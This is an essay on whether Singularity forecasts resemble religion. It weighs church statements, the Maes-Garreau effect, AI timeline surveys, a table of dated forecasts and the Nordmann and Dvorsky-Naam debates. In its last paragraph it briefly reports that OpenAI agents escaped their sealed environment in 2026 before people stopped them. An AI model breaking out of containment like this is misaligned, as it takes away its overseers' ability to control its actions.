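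In its note, the Vatican calls technical progress part of God's plan for creation. It says that the danger of AI destroying humanity demands serious attention, though it considers malicious use a more pressing concern. It rejects the belief that new technology will solve ecological problems without any moral change. Thoreau made much the same objection to Etzler in 1843.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, an authoritative kind of papal document, titled *Magnifica Humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the American bishops' conference, mentions that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the presentation in the Vatican. Church leaders and technology executives had been meeting privately for almost ten years. The report also quotes the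 Church's claim that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". If that is right, Kurzweil could at best have a companion who resembled his father.

In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI with dozens of evangelical leaders. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but denied that it would satisfy people's longing for a perfect world. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most Mormons belong, has been more cautious than Cannon. It said in 2024 that it would use AI to support, not replace, the connection between God and his children.

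## Does a likeness to religion count against the forecast?

Critics who call the Singularity a religion usually argue that the forecast is probably false because it sounds like a religious myth. Put that way, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

In cosmology, a theory that resembled a religious story turned out to be well supported. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked theories of this kind partly because they reminded him of the Book of Genesis. They did resemble it, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from every part of the sky. A hot, dense beginning explained the glow far better than Hoyle's own theory did, and most cosmologists accepted that the universe had begun that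 way.

### When belief is weak evidence

The critics have a better argument. Most people can't assess the case for the Singularity themselves, so they give some weight to the fact that clever, well-informed people believe in it. But that belief is good evidence only if those people would have stopped believing had the facts been different.

Suppose a bystander thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the Singularity is coming, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that 90 of every 100 enthusiasts would believe in it if it were coming, and only 10 if it were not. Learning that an enthusiast believes in it multiplies the odds by 90/10, which makes them 9 to 3, or 75 per cent. If the hope of escaping death is so strong that 80 would believe in it even if it were not coming, the multiplier is only 90/80, and the chance rises to 27 per cent.

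It does not fall below 25 per cent in either case. Wishful thinking makes the enthusiasts' belief weaker evidence for the forecast, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. A bystander who discovers wishful thinking should look at the believers' reasons instead of counting believers.

Even this argument works only if hope drives the forecasts. If it does, researchers should find that forecasters tend to predict a Singularity within their own lifetimes, because people who want it to save them need it to arrive before they die.

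### The Maes-Garreau effect

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, spoke at the 2011 Singularity Summit and came away suspicious. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* he writes that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. He cites the Copernican principle, that people should not assume they occupy a special place, and wishes a futurist would for once pick the year 2525 or 7510.

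The principle is a fair starting point, but specific evidence about timing outweighs it. Nobody could have built a thinking machine in 1200, so the chance of building one is not spread evenly over history. Some people have also been right to expect a major change in their own lifetimes. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped to produce one nine years later.

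In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. She did not keep the data. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. The Maes-Garreau effect is the alleged habit of dating a great breakthrough just before one's own expected death.

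Kelly's own law is looser. It holds that most of the favourable forecasts people make about technology fall within their own lifetimes. Only half of the Singularity predictions he collected did so, even on his assumption that everyone would live to 100, so they hardly support even this looser law. He also suggests an explanation that does not involve hope, which is that people find it hard to picture the world after their death and so imagine futures they might see.

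Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran a more careful test. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. For 55 predictions, the researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only twelve of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. An even spread over the sixty years around it would have put about ten there. An early tally of the same collection, which assumed that everyone would live to 80, also went against Kelly's looser law. In that tally, 31 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 beyond it.

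A later test used a cleaned version of the collection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added a few new ones, leaving 65 predictions. If the effect were strong, a 30-year-old forecaster would expect AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero, although another factor could be masking a weak effect.

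This kind of comparison is necessary because a single forecast can fit the effect by accident. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz et al., 2022) reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave even odds of human-level machines by 2060. A researcher who was then 38 would be 79 in 2060, which fits the effect, but so would any forecast about forty years ahead by someone in mid-career. In a later survey, researchers with more years in the field gave slightly later dates, if anything.

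Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the effect may still hold for mind uploading and the Singularity, where the motive is much stronger. Kurzweil fits it quite well. The Singularity looks too late to help him, since an American man of his age can expect to live about nine more years, until 2035. But Correio do Estado's *Cientista prevê que humanos poderão parar de envelhecer a partir de 2032* reports that he expects medicine from 2032, when he will be 84, to give people back a year of life for every year they live.

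### Forecasters who expect disaster

Vinge could also have hoped to live to see the Singularity he forecast, but hope is a poor explanation of his forecast. His 1993 symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gives a window from 2005 to 2030, when he would have been between 60 and 85. He died in 2024 at 79. He thought human extinction was possible, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

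If hope were the main reason people expect AI soon, those people should also expect it to go well. AI Impacts proposed checking this across many forecasters. Prominent counterexamples include Yudkowsky and Coxon, who fear catastrophe because they think superintelligence may come soon.

Apocalyptic religion has always included disaster, and many believers have looked forward to it, as critics can point out. But those believers expect to be saved, whereas Vinge's superhuman machines would make no exception for the people who predicted them. Critics could say that forecasters are moved by fear as well as hope, but then their theory would fit any early forecast. Sceptics also have motives, such as wanting to look level-headed.

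A more ordinary complaint, that the people who speak up are unrepresentative, has better support. AI Impacts compared people who had volunteered a date in public with similar people who had been surveyed, and found that those surveyed gave dates roughly a decade later. People with a surprising opinion are probably keener to announce it. The public debate therefore makes AI seem closer than the average researcher thinks it is, even if every speaker is sincere.

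### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern in the dates, with just over a third of the predictions putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecast at that distance makes the forecaster's work look relevant and is unlikely to be proved wrong before they retire. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern, so people have predicted human-level AI in "about twenty years" before and been wrong.

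The paper also claimed that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this claim to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong recounted with the correct groups, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working towards human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The lifespan test did not depend on the misread column.

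In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin repeats the old joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke depends on the distance staying the same, but in surveys of researchers it has shrunk. The 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Researchers put a similar milestone 41 years away in a 2019 survey and 24 years away in 2023.

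The researchers' beliefs changed greatly after language models improved, so those beliefs depend at least partly on events. Kurzweil has not changed his date since 2005, which could mean that he ignores evidence or that he has seen no reason to change it.

### The record of dated forecasts

The dated forecasts can also be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position at the end of 2026 |
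|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer fools 30 per cent of questioners in a five-minute conversation | About 2000 | Failed, but a model did far better in 2025 |
| Good, 1960s: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed, unless the methods of 2023 turn out to be enough |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | First half true, second half open |
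| Kurzweil, 1999: predictions about life in 2019 | 2019 | More than half false |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Most of the failed forecasts were too early. Turing's came true 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and say which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a human-like persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

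In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people. In October 2025 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave it an 85 per cent chance of passing in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The result may not settle whether a machine has human-level intelligence, because philosophers still disagree about what passing shows, as *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) explains.

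Kurzweil has rated his predictions as more accurate than volunteer assessors have. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of 108 predictions in his 1999 book to have been "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. Volunteers who assessed his predictions for that year found about half right and half wrong. They rated his predictions for 2019 lower, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Slashdot reports that 12 per cent were rated true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller seems to be in the room.

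His forecast for 2029 has held up much better. Many experts thought it too bold in 1999, according to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032, so both 2029 and the end of Vinge's window fall between the two dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for systems better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such systems arrive this century.

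Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. AI may already be close to meeting the looser ones, since it writes proofs and out-argues debate champions, but it is further from meeting the stricter ones, and would be further still if they also required laboratory work. This disagreement will soon matter because Kurzweil's deadline is three years away.

### What progress inherited from Christianity

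Critics compare more than the predicted dates with religion. Karl Löwith claimed that the whole idea that history is heading somewhere good is Christian hope without God. Hans Blumenberg traced belief in progress to experience instead of theology, but he did not reject all of Löwith's claim.

In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Blumenberg accepted that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for, and that the question outlasted many people's faith in the Christian answer. Thinkers then stretched the idea of progress to answer it. The idea had started as the modest claim that astronomers who pool their observations will know more than their predecessors, and it became a claim about the destiny of humanity. Blumenberg used the term "reoccupation" for this process, in which a new idea moves into the position that an old one has left.

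Kurzweil's forecast that computers will keep getting cheaper and match human intelligence by 2029 is startling, but it extends a measured trend. He also forecasts that the universe will wake up, which answers a question that religion used to answer and isn't supported by falling computer prices. A critic can fairly say that this second forecast owes much of its appeal to religion, but that casts no doubt on the first.

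### Nordmann's objection on the merits

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, accuses believers in the Singularity of wishful thinking, but his main arguments concern the evidence and don't depend on any likeness to religion. He first denies that progress has been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less change.

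He then attacks extending past trends into the future. Moore's law, the regular doubling of chips' computing power, held partly because manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep up, and they always expected it to meet physical limits. He says believers in the Singularity extend the trend indefinitely and apply it to fields such as medicine and brain science, where nobody has shown that it holds.

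His example is the brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands. People could send 2 bits a minute this way in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. The two measurements don't support that date or any other, because many curves fit them and someone has to choose one. A straight line gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or 21 letters. If the speed keeps growing twentyfold every four years, as it did between the two measurements, it reaches about 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020, some 200 times as fast as speech.

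The enthusiasts were wrong about 2020, but progress has still been faster than Nordmann's reasoning suggested. In 2021 a paralysed man wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, and two years later research teams turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann thought the need for great concentration would hold the devices back until scientists knew much more about how thoughts relate to the brain. Engineers got a long way without reading thoughts, by decoding the signals for moving the hand or mouth. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reports that the devices of 2026 only help patients, whereas Kurzweil expects them to make healthy people cleverer in the 2030s.

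Nordmann's claims are about facts, so readers can also find his mistakes. He wrote that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", although the American death rate from stroke had fallen by about 70 per cent since 1970. Even if his argument about his grandmother were correct, it would not count against Good's intelligence explosion, which does not depend on any earlier acceleration.

Nordmann's question about curves applies to AI today. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) argues that cautious people should now give more weight to trends in benchmarks and revenue than to the Forecasting Research Institute's results. One reader, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that the revenue is just as consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful products that never lead to general intelligence. *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts about that year mostly overestimated AI's advances.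 AI developers, like the chip manufacturers, sustain their trend partly by spending more and more on it, so Nordmann would ask what happens when the spending stops growing.

### Dvorsky and Naam

The futurist George Dvorsky objected when *Popular Science* called the Singularity a faith-based initiative steeped in science fiction. He answered that speculative fiction has some power to predict, and that technology really might escape people's understanding and control. He then debated the novelist Ramez Naam, whom the magazine had described as a sceptic. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the two agree that machines could in principle become more intelligent than people, but Naam thinks this is much harder to achieve than enthusiasts believe.

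Naam objects to the word "Singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and he thinks that using such a grand term for clever software gives it a "quasi-religious" aura. In his view, people then reason carelessly and assume that the Singularity will take care of their health, the climate and poverty. Dvorsky replied that nobody expects infinite ability, only a very high level of it in a short time. He was happy to drop the word and speak of a machine intelligence explosion.

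Even setting the word aside, they still disagreed about how fast machines could improve. Naam pointed out that many computing problems get harder so quickly that extra power hardly helps. If a program has to check every combination of a set of items, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Dvorsky hoped that running many processors side by side would make up the difference, but a thousand of them would also add only about ten items. A better reply is that few practical problems need a perfect answer. For example, delivery companies plan good routes without finding the shortest one.

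Naam trusted people to keep building safeguards, as they had with firewalls and spam filters, while Dvorsky expected a superintelligence to get round them. OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent, did get out of their sealed environment in July 2026, but people detected the break-in and stopped it within days.
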